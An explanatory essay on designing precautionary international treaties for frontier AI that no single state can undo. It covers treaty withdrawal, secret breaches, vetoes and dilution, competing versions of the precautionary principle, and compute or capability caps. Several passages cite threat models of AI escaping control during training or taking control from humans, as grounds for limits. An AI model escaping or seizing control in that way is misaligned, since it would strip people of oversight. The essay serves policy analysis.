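# Precautionary International Rules for AI That One or a Few States Cannot Undo

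## What such a framework is, and the ways one state can undo it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few large companies build them. Superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some of the people who work on frontier AI, and many who don't, think that moving from frontier AI to superintelligence could end in catastrophe. The AI company Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a share prospectus that leaked in September 2026, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Others think the danger is speculative, or that delay would do more harm than good, and no experiment can safely settle the disagreement in advance.

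Some proposals respond to that uncertainty with an international agreement to limit the development of the most capable systems before anyone has proved them dangerous. States would write the agreement so that no single state or small group of states could undo it. No such agreement exists.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement, usually between states, that creates obligations in international law. As a rule, it binds only those that consent to it. States usually join in two steps. A government first signs the treaty to signal support, and later ratifies it, often after a vote in its parliament. Ratification is the step that counts as consent. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not bind it for years, because most treaties with many members enter into force, or start to bind, only once a set number of states, or a named list of them, have ratified.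 A state that the treaty binds is called a party, and any other state is a non-party.

The first legally binding international treaty on AI shows how long the gap between those steps can be. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention enters into force about three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU had deposited on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so after two years the convention still had none of the three member-state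 ratifications it needs and was not binding on anyone. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified.

### Why the proposals join precaution to resistance against defection

*Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, was an early statement of both demands. Two of its five principles matter here. One is that governance should be "precautionary", because the possible losses from AI are catastrophic and the possible gains do not offset them. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted governments to adapt the precautionary principle (a family of rules saying that serious possible harm can justify protective action before it is scientifically certain) and write it into any regime for AI. The other is that governance should be "impermeable", meaning easy to join, hard to leave and without gaps, since a single defection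 could let a dangerous model escape. This was partly because software costs almost nothing to copy, so they expected released models to end up everywhere, and they thought one malign model could wreak havoc even if most models were safe. The piece was a short magazine article with no treaty clauses, but its pairing of the two principles has lasted.

It makes sense to pair precaution with protection against defection, because states are unusually tempted to abandon a precautionary limit. When states ban something after a disaster, everyone has seen the harm the ban is meant to prevent. Under a limit adopted beforehand, governments must give up visible economic and military gains to prevent a harm that has not happened. Each year without a disaster makes the limit look more wasteful, even if the limit is what prevented one. The gain from leaving also grows, since a state that defects while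 its rivals comply can advance the frontier alone. Bremmer and Suleyman pointed to the same pressure when they described the United States and China as each wanting AI supremacy and wanting to deny it to the other.

Partial compliance may also achieve very little. If nine of ten equal polluters cut their emissions, air quality improves by roughly nine-tenths of what is possible. But if the harm is an AI system that escapes human control, or one that gives its owner decisive power over everyone else, the world does not become nine-tenths as safe when nine of ten states abstain. Those nine give up almost as much as they would under full compliance, while the outcome still depends on the tenth.

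That argument can be taken too far. A limit that some states evade might still gain time, reduce the number of teams racing, or push the work into a country with fewer chips and engineers. The value of these effects depends on how the danger arises, which people disagree about. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted governance to be "agile", meaning quick to correct itself, but states may struggle to fix an agreement that none of them can undo. Precaution means acting before the evidence is in, so the first version of the limits could well be wrong.

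### Five ways to undo an agreement

A state can undo an agreement in at least five ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others, so the term "defection" is too coarse to guide the design of a framework.

The simplest way is never to join. A non-party breaks no promise when it builds what the parties have agreed not to build. Most states could stay out of an AI agreement without much effect, but one with the chips, engineers and money could defeat it just by staying out. This is a current problem, since Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology policy office, argued at a summit in India in February 2026 for rejecting global governance of AI in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

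A party can also withdraw by announcing its departure and leaving under the treaty's own terms. Withdrawal is lawful and public, so the other parties get some warning. How useful that warning is depends on breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build the prohibited system after deciding to break or leave the agreement. If the treaty requires three months' notice and breakout takes two years, the other parties have time to bargain, sanction or prepare. If breakout takes six weeks, the state could have the system before the notice period ends.

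A secret breach is worse for the other parties because the cheating state gives no notice, remains a party and continues to benefit from their restraint. Even unfounded suspicion can do damage. A government that suspects its rival of running a hidden project has a reason to start its own, and the agreement can then collapse over a breach that never occurred. Verification, the means by which parties check on each other, therefore has to reassure compliant states that others are complying, as well as detect breaches.

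Even if inspectors catch a violation, a state can still undo the agreement by blocking enforcement with a veto, which is the power of one member to stop a decision by refusing consent. The rule then remains on the books, but the known violation has no consequences. The obvious example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can block a resolution. A treaty that sent violations there would let the two states whose violations would matter most block enforcement against themselves.

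The last way is to weaken the rules from within. The state remains a party and complies with the agreement while working to change what it requires, such as by raising a threshold, adding an exemption or cutting the inspectors' budget. This can start before there is a treaty. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the drafting of the Council of Europe convention partly from interviews. The United States, which had no domestic AI law to guide its negotiators, pressed for a treaty that would regulate only public uses of AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom joined it in seeking flexibility over private companies. The European Commission and many EU governments made concessions because they preferred wide membership to an ambitious text that few countries would adopt.

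The negotiators did this to keep states from undoing the treaty by never joining, but it opened another way to undo it. Similar trade-offs are common in this subject. Making exit harder may deter cautious states from joining, and abolishing the veto may keep the great powers out. A designer who assesses a proposal against only one of the five ways to undo it will usually overrate it.

### How long an agreement lasts if any departure is fatal

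An agreement is much less likely to last if many states can each end it by leaving. Suppose that any departure destroys the agreement, and that each state capable of building the prohibited system has a 1% chance of leaving in any given year, independently of the others. The agreement survives *T* years only if all *n* capable states stay every year, which has a probability of 0.99^(*n* × *T*). Over 20 years, the chance of survival is about 13% with ten states (0.99^200) and about 67% with two (0.99^40).

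The 1% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. Here is the chance of surviving 20 years for some other values.

| Yearly chance that each state leaves | 2 capable states | 5 capable states | 10 capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

For a ten-state agreement to have a 90% chance of lasting 20 years, each state's yearly chance of leaving would have to be about one in 1,900. That would be hard to achieve with any exit clause, given that governments change every few years.

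The other approach is to design the agreement to survive a departure. Suppose each of the ten states still has a 1% chance of leaving each year, but the remaining parties can contain a single defector, for example by denying it chips. The agreement then fails only when a second state leaves, and its chance of lasting 20 years rises from 13% to about 43%. If it can survive two departures, the chance is about 73%. Being able to lose one or two members helps this agreement about as much as making every member several times less likely to leave, and it may be easier to arrange.

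The model leaves out a great deal, and the omissions don't all point the same way:

- **States do not decide independently.** A war or a technical breakthrough could tempt all of them at once. Oddly, if each state's own 1% stays fixed, this helps: ten states that always moved together would behave like one, and the agreement would last 20 years with probability 0.99^20, about 82%. Contagion is a different matter. When one state's exit makes the next one likelier, the benefit of being able to absorb a departure shrinks.
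- **The chance need not be constant.** It could fall as inspections become routine and governments build up trust. It could also climb steeply as the prohibited systems become cheaper to build, and cheaper building would add to the number of capable states as well.
- **Other states react.** The 1% takes no account of what a departing state expects to happen to it, and changing that expectation is the whole purpose of deterrence.
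- **Leaving is not the same as succeeding.** A state that withdraws still has to build the system, and it might fail, be talked round, or find that the system is harmless.
- **Twenty years may be the wrong horizon.** If the limits were needed for only five years, while researchers solved some safety problem, the ten-state figure would be 0.99^50, about 61%.

The calculation also covers only departures. It assumes that every capable state has already joined, and it leaves out secret breaches, vetoes and dilution. The 13% is therefore not a forecast, but the calculation still shows that small individual risks compound quickly when any capable state can end the agreement.

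### What exists in December 2026

No arrangement in place or on offer at the end of 2026 limits how capable an AI system may become, so there is no such limit yet for a state to undo. The five-way test still shows how far each arrangement is from the proposed framework.

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty among them, and it does poorly. China has not signed it. Because China took no part in the drafting, it could join only by invitation, which any existing party could block under Article 31. A party may leave at any time without giving reasons, and under Article 35 its departure takes effect after a little over three months. The convention covers so little of frontier development that there is hardly anything for a party to breach in secret. It excludes national defence, excuses parties from applying the rules to activities that protect their national security, and mostly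 exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, which is the stage at which a precautionary limit would have to apply. Each party sets up its own oversight body. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so there is no enforcement for any of them to veto.

No state can dilute the convention's text alone, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect, but the same rule lets a single state stop the others from tightening it. The convention's coverage of private companies is easier to dilute, because each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and may change that declaration at any time. Norway has chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine to take other measures, while the EU will rely on its own AI Act. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for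 private companies and national security to limit the convention's effect. Its drafters meant it to protect human rights and democracy from AI in use, not to hold back superintelligence.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less relevant to this subject than its name suggests. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI of every kind. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It says companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control: internal monitoring of what the models can do, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows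 that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord offers little defence against defection. Its only state party is the government that convened it, and other governments have no way to join. A company that dropped out would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. The one feature a treaty might borrow is the outside auditor, which offers some protection against secret breaches, at least where the company wants an honest audit.

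Britain's proposal is newer and vaguer. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain would pursue a "Manchester Compact" to this end during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, as EconoTimes reported in *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (2026). It is attractive because the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus and issues political declarations, so a reluctant member could hold out for softer wording, sign it, and later ignore it without breaking any law.

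The strongest intervention of the year required no international agreement. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The episode is decent evidence that a government with frontier companies on its soil can pull a model from use, which parties to a treaty would need to be able to do. But the restriction lasted less than three weeks, and the US could end it without any other state's consent.

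Calls for firmer rules on AI multiplied in September 2026. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international chemical weapons inspectorate, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments should do for AI what they had done for nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, called for an outright ban on superintelligent AI without waiting for another warning shot. At the United Nations, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, but also demanded licensing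 before development and before release, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Few of these were calls for a treaty in the strict sense. The 22 countries declared a principle, and Aguirre addressed his list to each country separately, as a matter of national law. Guterres has called for legally binding international rules, but on the narrower subject of weapons that kill without human involvement (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). On the day Guterres asked for pacing, President Trump told the same UN meeting that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

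## Choosing a precautionary rule

To turn the calls of September 2026 into a treaty, states would first have to agree on what justifies a limit that nobody has yet shown to be necessary. Invoking the precautionary principle does not settle this, because the term refers to many different rules, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case.

Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the principle. The damage condition names the kind of harm that matters. The knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence must be that an activity could cause that harm. The remedy states what must happen when both conditions hold, which can be anything from more research to a ban. Three well-known versions define these parts as follows.

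| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Strong version | Any substantial harm | An uncertain potential for harm | Ban the activity unless the developer shows it is safe enough |
| Catastrophe version | Catastrophe only | A scientifically plausible way it could happen | Take measures to prevent it |

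Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, bars them from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This demands little, since, as Turner and Hartzell observed, someone who takes no precautions still complies so long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as the excuse. A government could cite expense instead. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called weak versions like this a truism. But in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) also cited a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem, so even a weak version rules out a position that some people held.

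The strong version moves the burden of proof to the "proponent of an activity", as about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists declared in 1998 at a meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, described a blunter form, which Sunstein reproduces. It prohibits any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters can show "no appreciable risk". How harsh this is depends on the standard of proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, developers would have to prove safety to some threshold, and it is a misconception that they would have to prove absolute safety. Putting the burden on companies also forces them to study the danger, which they might prefer not to know about if they could sell a product until somebody else proved harm.

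The catastrophe version ignores lesser harms. One formula, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* (2017), requires preventive measures "when an activity can lead to a catastrophe", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The rule's scope depends heavily on what "can" means. Manson examined a version in which bare possibility is enough. Most defenders require more, and Hopster, a philosopher who has proposed his own version, reports general agreement that the threat must be "a realistic possibility, rather than a far-fetched fantasy".

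### The argument for applying the catastrophe version to AI

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone, or permanently take control of the future away from humanity.
2. This danger is realistic, and not merely conceivable.
3. Nobody can give it a reliable probability, and waiting for proof could mean waiting for the catastrophe.
4. Governments can take measures that would make it much less likely without creating a comparable danger.
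5. When all of that is true, governments should take those measures before they have proof.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a simpler argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Experts disagree on the exact probability of extinction but generally agree that it is above zero, and they argue that the harm would be large enough for this to justify precaution. Separately, they conclude that international law already obliges states to act. *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, a blog post responding to the US government's plan of July 2025, makes the same argument based on a "non-trivial possibility" of an existential threat.

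A "non-trivial" probability of disaster is a better starting point for a precautionary rule than a probability "above zero". Almost any disaster has a probability above zero, including disasters that an AI treaty might cause, so a rule based on that threshold can't single out AI. Supporters therefore need to show that the probability of an AI disaster is non-trivial, and they mostly rely on expert estimates to do so.

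The most-cited survey dates from October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 published AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Two prominent figures have since given higher numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told CBS News in April 2025 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI taking control from humans. In September 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. People with a good forecasting record have tended to give lower estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median "superforecaster" gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance, against 3% for the median AI specialist.

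Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they answer different questions (Amodei's "very badly" need not mean extinction), the people who volunteer a number to journalists are not a representative sample, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Sunstein asked rhetorically in 2024 whether the right figure for horrific harm from AI within 50 years was 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and on what basis anyone could answer.

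Still, the estimates can support the second premise without being accurate. If many people who build these systems, and some who profit from them, think the danger is real, that is fair evidence that it is not a fantasy, though weaker evidence than a worked-out mechanism or a dangerous incident. Relying on the estimates is in some tension with the third premise, because the more one trusts them, the less one can claim that no probabilities exist. The sensible middle position is what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, where people can defend a range of probabilities but no particular figure within it, although for AI even the range is disputed.

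### The objection that precaution forbids every option

In 2003, Sunstein objected to the strong version of the principle. He thought it gave no guidance, rather than bad guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing.

His examples were mostly mundane. Strict testing keeps unsafe medicines off the market but delays good ones, and some patients die waiting. A ban on nuclear power removes the chance of a meltdown but probably means burning more coal. Costly limits on arsenic in tap water may push people onto private wells with more arsenic in them. In each case, a rule against running unproven risks would forbid both the regulation and the thing it regulates.

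An AI treaty has the same problem. The strong version bars a company from releasing a new model because nobody can show that the model carries no appreciable risk. Nobody can show that about the treaty either, since it might delay a drug that would have saved many people or give the lead in AI to a state that stayed out. A government that applied the rule evenly could not sign the treaty, and it could not refuse to sign either, because refusing also carries risk.

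Sunstein argued that people still find the principle helpful because they apply it to whichever risk they happen to be looking at. They give more weight to losses relative to the status quo than to gains that never arrive, and they notice vivid dangers more than dull ones. This is a fair warning to anyone who finds it obvious that precaution favours limits on AI, because someone who worries mainly about falling behind China may find it equally obvious that precaution favours building faster.

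The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one reply, that Sunstein attacked a rule few people hold. Most versions require a severe danger, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This answers the arsenic case, but it doesn't fully defend the catastrophe version, which Manson compared to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, there is a God who punishes people for believing on those grounds. Similarly, a halt to AI could end in catastrophe, perhaps because a plague arrives that only better AI could have stopped. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, the rule forbids the halt too.

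Raising the standard of evidence from "possible" to "realistic" rules out the more fanciful scenarios on both sides. But as the philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), it fails whenever a precaution's own dangers are realistic. A treaty that major powers enforced against each other by threat of war would be one example.

### Gardiner's conditions for reasoning from the worst case

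In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, defended a restricted version of the precautionary principle. He started from maximin, a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose option A either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and option B either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B, which looks wise if you know nothing about the odds.

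As a general rule maximin is far too timid. It would have you prefer an option worth 7 or 6 to one worth 15 or 5, giving up a possible 8 to protect 1. So Gardiner, who borrowed most of his conditions from John Rawls, confined it to cases where:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee;
- the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes; and
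- those outcomes are realistic.

Few people would deny that human extinction is unacceptable or that reliable probabilities are lacking, and the estimates above give some support for treating the threat as realistic. The AI case is weakest on the condition that a government care little about the gains it would give up. Sunstein (2024) wrote in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that eliminating AI's worst cases would also forfeit "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", and a government that believed this could hardly meet that condition.

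Supporters of a limit can answer that people would keep the AI systems they have and lose only what more capable ones would have added while the limit lasted. This is a good answer in part, but the delay would be no small loss to someone who died in the meantime of a disease that those systems might have helped cure. A bolder answer draws on Jonathan Aldred, who reads the condition as meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. That reading is too strict, because it would require governments to give up anything that made extinction even slightly more likely, whatever good it did.

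I̶n the strict sense, then, AI probably fails Gardiner's test.

It comes closer to the softer test Sunstein proposed in 2024, which is to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much one gives up by avoiding it. He doubted that maximin could work as a general policy, since a society facing a thousand uncertain catastrophes would ruin itself trying to prevent them all. But he endorsed strong protective measures where the threat of catastrophe is genuine and waiting to learn more is imprudent, and he included AI among his examples. Sunstein, the precautionary principle's best-known critic, had already defended a version of it for catastrophes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). Treaty drafters have reason to keep the limit narrow, because the argument for it gets stronger as it blocks fewer benefits.

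When Steel restates Gardiner's conditions, he adds that the precaution must ensure that the catastrophe will not happen. An AI treaty that one state can undo does not ensure this, which matters a great deal under maximin. The values below are invented, with catastrophe set at −1,000.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous and the limit holds | AI is dangerous and the limit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
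| Limit | 20 | 20 | −1,010 |

If an AI treaty might fail, the worst outcome with it is slightly worse than the worst outcome without it, because the states bear the treaty's burdens and still suffer the catastrophe. Although maximin at first seems to favor such a treaty, it therefore recommends no limit, however likely the treaty is to hold.

Minimax regret, a rival rule, avoids this. It measures how far each option falls short of the best choice in each column, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Having no limit could leave states 1,020 worse off than the best choice would (the middle column), while having one could leave them at most 80 worse off. Minimax regret therefore favours the limit, and would do so until the forgone gains were about as large as the loss from the catastrophe. Its weakness is that it also ignores probability, so it would recommend the same treaty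 even if the treaty had a one-in-a-billion chance of holding.

### Steel's demands for consistency and proportionality

Steel thought Gardiner had made the problem too easy, because nearly every decision rule recommends a precaution that is sure to work and requires giving up almost nothing. Gardiner's rule therefore doesn't make the hard cases any easier. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) is more dismissive, and denies that the rule even matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases.

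In Steel's own account, governments should first avoid any decision rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. They then choose a harm, a standard of evidence and a response to suit the case. Their choice must be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, governments should prefer the less costly.

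Climate policy illustrates the consistency test. Steel argued that climate change could be catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people, but that an effective carbon tax, estimated to cost 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, would not be. A rule against risking catastrophe therefore supports the tax without also ruling it out.

Besides answering Sunstein, the test helps distinguish between possible limits on AI. A licensing system for frontier training would probably pass, since its likely costs are economic. Bombing another nuclear power's data centres would probably fail, because it could realistically cause nuclear war, which is itself a catastrophe. Efficiency would then favour a cap on the most capable systems over a ban on all AI, if the cap gave the same protection.

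Manson reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and was not fully persuaded. He objected that Steel never defined "catastrophe" and instead gave one example that everybody would call catastrophic and another that nobody would. He also worried about counting the same harm more than once if regulators applied a cautious rule to a risk assessment written by cautious scientists. Both objections apply to AI. A ten-year delay in medical progress might cause many millions of deaths, and somebody would have to decide whether that counted as a catastrophe. And if evaluators have already made their estimates cautious, negotiators who add their own safety margin may not know how cautious the final limit is.

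### The case against precaution for AI in particular

Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, favors what he calls permissionless innovation, under which developers are generally free to build new systems without a regulator's approval. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that refusing approval leads to fewer new products, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs. He also argues that people find better and safer ways of doing things by trial and error, and cites historical work arguing that regulation cut this process short for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

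The obvious reply is that trial and error works only when people survive the errors. Thierer does not claim otherwise, and he allows that some uses of AI may need precaution, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. It is odd to accept precaution there and resist it for extinction, unless one thinks the extinction scenario is unrealistic or the remedy would make things worse. Thierer relies mainly on the second reason, asking whether attempts to control AI could create bigger existential risks than they removed. Under Steel's consistency test, supporters of precaution must answer that question.

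His point about learning still holds, but more narrowly. Researchers may be unable to find out how to control some AI systems without building something close to them, so a limit that stopped all such work could prevent anyone from learning how. The economist Alan Randall argued that a good remedy should produce evidence as well as protection. An AI treaty could do this by allowing supervised experiments.

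*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024) objects on more technical grounds to regulation like the EU's AI Act, which sorts applications by expected risk and imposes duties to match. The paper traces this approach to the precautionary principle and argues that it suits older "big data" systems better than generative models such as ChatGPT, which come from a different computing paradigm. It recommends setting rules case by case for specific applications.

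This is a reasonable criticism of risk categories, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use and whoever assigns it to a category is partly guessing. But the same fact counts against the paper's remedy when the danger is loss of control. If a model escaped during training, no one would have applied it to anything yet, so there would be no case to regulate. The criticism is also weak against a limit on the model's capability, because setting that limit does not depend on predicting how people will use the model.

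### One decision under each rule

Suppose a company has built a model and wants to release it. Evaluators have described a plausible way it could escape control and cause a catastrophe. Their best guess is a 1% chance, but their individual estimates range from 0.01% to 10%, and none of them would defend a precise number. The model would speed up drug research, but nobody has described a realistic way that withholding it would cause a catastrophe.

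| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Rio | Release is allowed. The government may not use uncertainty as an excuse for skipping cost-effective safeguards. |
| Strong version | No release until the company shows that there is no appreciable risk. Applied evenly, no withholding either, since patients may die. |
| Catastrophe version, bare possibility | No release, and no withholding. |
| Catastrophe version, realistic threat | Prevent the catastrophe. The rule does not settle whether that takes a ban or something less. |
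| Gardiner | Withhold, if the drug research matters little. Otherwise no verdict. |
| Steel | Use the least costly safeguard that protects well enough, which may mean withholding the model. |

The rules also differ when the probability is known. If the evaluators learned that the chance of catastrophe was exactly 1%, the model would be just as dangerous, but Gardiner's rule would no longer apply, because it requires the probabilities to be unknown. Steel's would still apply. If the chance of killing all eight billion people were one in ten million, the expected toll would be 800 deaths. A useful medical model could easily save more lives than that, so a regulator who weighed expected harms and benefits might approve it, while the bare-possibility version would still forbid it. At 1%, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, which is reason to hesitate even without a precautionary rule.

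Small risks also accumulate over repeated releases. If a treaty allowed any release with a risk of catastrophe of up to 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe after 50 independent releases at that limit would be about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). Drafters would do better to cap the total risk over the life of the agreement, if they can find a credible way to measure it.

### How a badly chosen rule shows itself

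A badly chosen rule forbids everything or nothing, and drafters can check for both problems before they sign. They can check for the first by applying the rule to the treaty itself and to having no treaty. If the rule forbids every option, officials will choose on other grounds and cite the rule afterwards. A related sign is that the verdict changes with how the choice is described. For example, the rule may forbid "releasing the model" when the question is about the company, and "withholding the model" when it is about the patients.

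Drafters can test whether a rule forbids anything by asking whether a government that intends to change none of its plans could comply. Under the Rio Declaration's wording it could, by arguing that no safeguard was cost-effective. Drafters can also ask what evidence of danger would oblige a party to act. If nobody can name any, the rule has no practical effect.

A rule that passes both checks might cover the death of a large part of humanity, or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. It would apply when independent scientists find a plausible mechanism by which a given class of system could cause such harm. Parties would then refuse permission to build such systems until the developer meets a stated standard of safety. Parties must also apply the same test of harm and evidence to the response itself, and choose the least burdensome response that passes and protects well enough.

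The parties would argue most over what counts as "plausible". Turner and Hartzell found that versions of the principle become less credible as they become more precise, and the standard of evidence illustrates why. Under a high standard, the parties would need the most proof when they know the least, and the rule would go unused. But if they set the standard low, any disaster someone can imagine would qualify, including those imagined by the treaty's opponents.

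## Turning the rule into limits on AI development

Inspectors can count chips and read training records, but they cannot measure whether a class of AI system could plausibly cause a catastrophe, so they could not directly enforce a rule that depends on that question. Drafters therefore have to limit something that inspectors can observe and that is linked closely enough to the danger to serve as a proxy.

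### What a treaty could limit

Developers build a modern AI system in stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from very large amounts of text and other data, which sets its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). In post-training, developers adjust the weights, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Running the finished model is called inference. A treaty could limit any of these stages, or the research behind them.

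*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and finds that most would regulate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can be more dangerous. Compute also depends on expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain, so governments have a reasonable chance of tracking it. The EU's AI Act already treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk". Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds, between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. A compute limit misses small models that turn out to be dangerous and restricts large ones that are harmless.

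A capability limit would apply to what a system can do, however much compute went into it. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, works this way. If a model reaches a "High" level of capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI does not release it until the risk has been sufficiently reduced. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. But a developer has to train a model, or most of it, before anyone can test it.

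Limits on research would act earlier, by stopping people from discovering methods that make dangerous systems cheap to train. They are also the most intrusive, since they restrict what people may study and publish.

The mildest option is to limit deployment, for example by requiring a government review before release. This could keep the public from getting a model that helps people build weapons. It would do nothing about a model that escaped during training, or one that a company used only in-house to build the next model.

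### Miotti's compute cap

Andrea Miotti drafted a treaty to ban superintelligence three years before his 2026 call for such a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for armies as well as companies. Developers and users of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The parties would review the upper threshold at least once a year, and Miotti expected them to lower both thresholds as algorithms improved.

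The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they use. This covers small, dangerous models that the cap would miss, but only in principle, because the draft includes no test for whether a system has reached human level. It defines human-level AI as matching people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and by late 2026 a government could argue that models already on sale do that.

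The draft's definitions are also a problem. They count only 32-bit operations, whereas companies now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a lawyer could argue from the literal text that the cap barely applies to them. That would be easy to fix, but two treaties with the same headline number can impose quite different limits if they count operations differently.

### A treaty that pauses development only when evaluators find danger

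Scholefield and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with no fixed ceiling. Government AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous abilities, would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. They would examine each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the parties to the treaty would have to ensure that its development paused.

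This is easier to win support for than a ban because it imposes little burden unless evaluators find a problem. It is also better suited to unexpected dangers than a list of forbidden abilities would be, since the institutes may consider any kind of risk. Unlike several other proposals, it has no exemption for an international laboratory.

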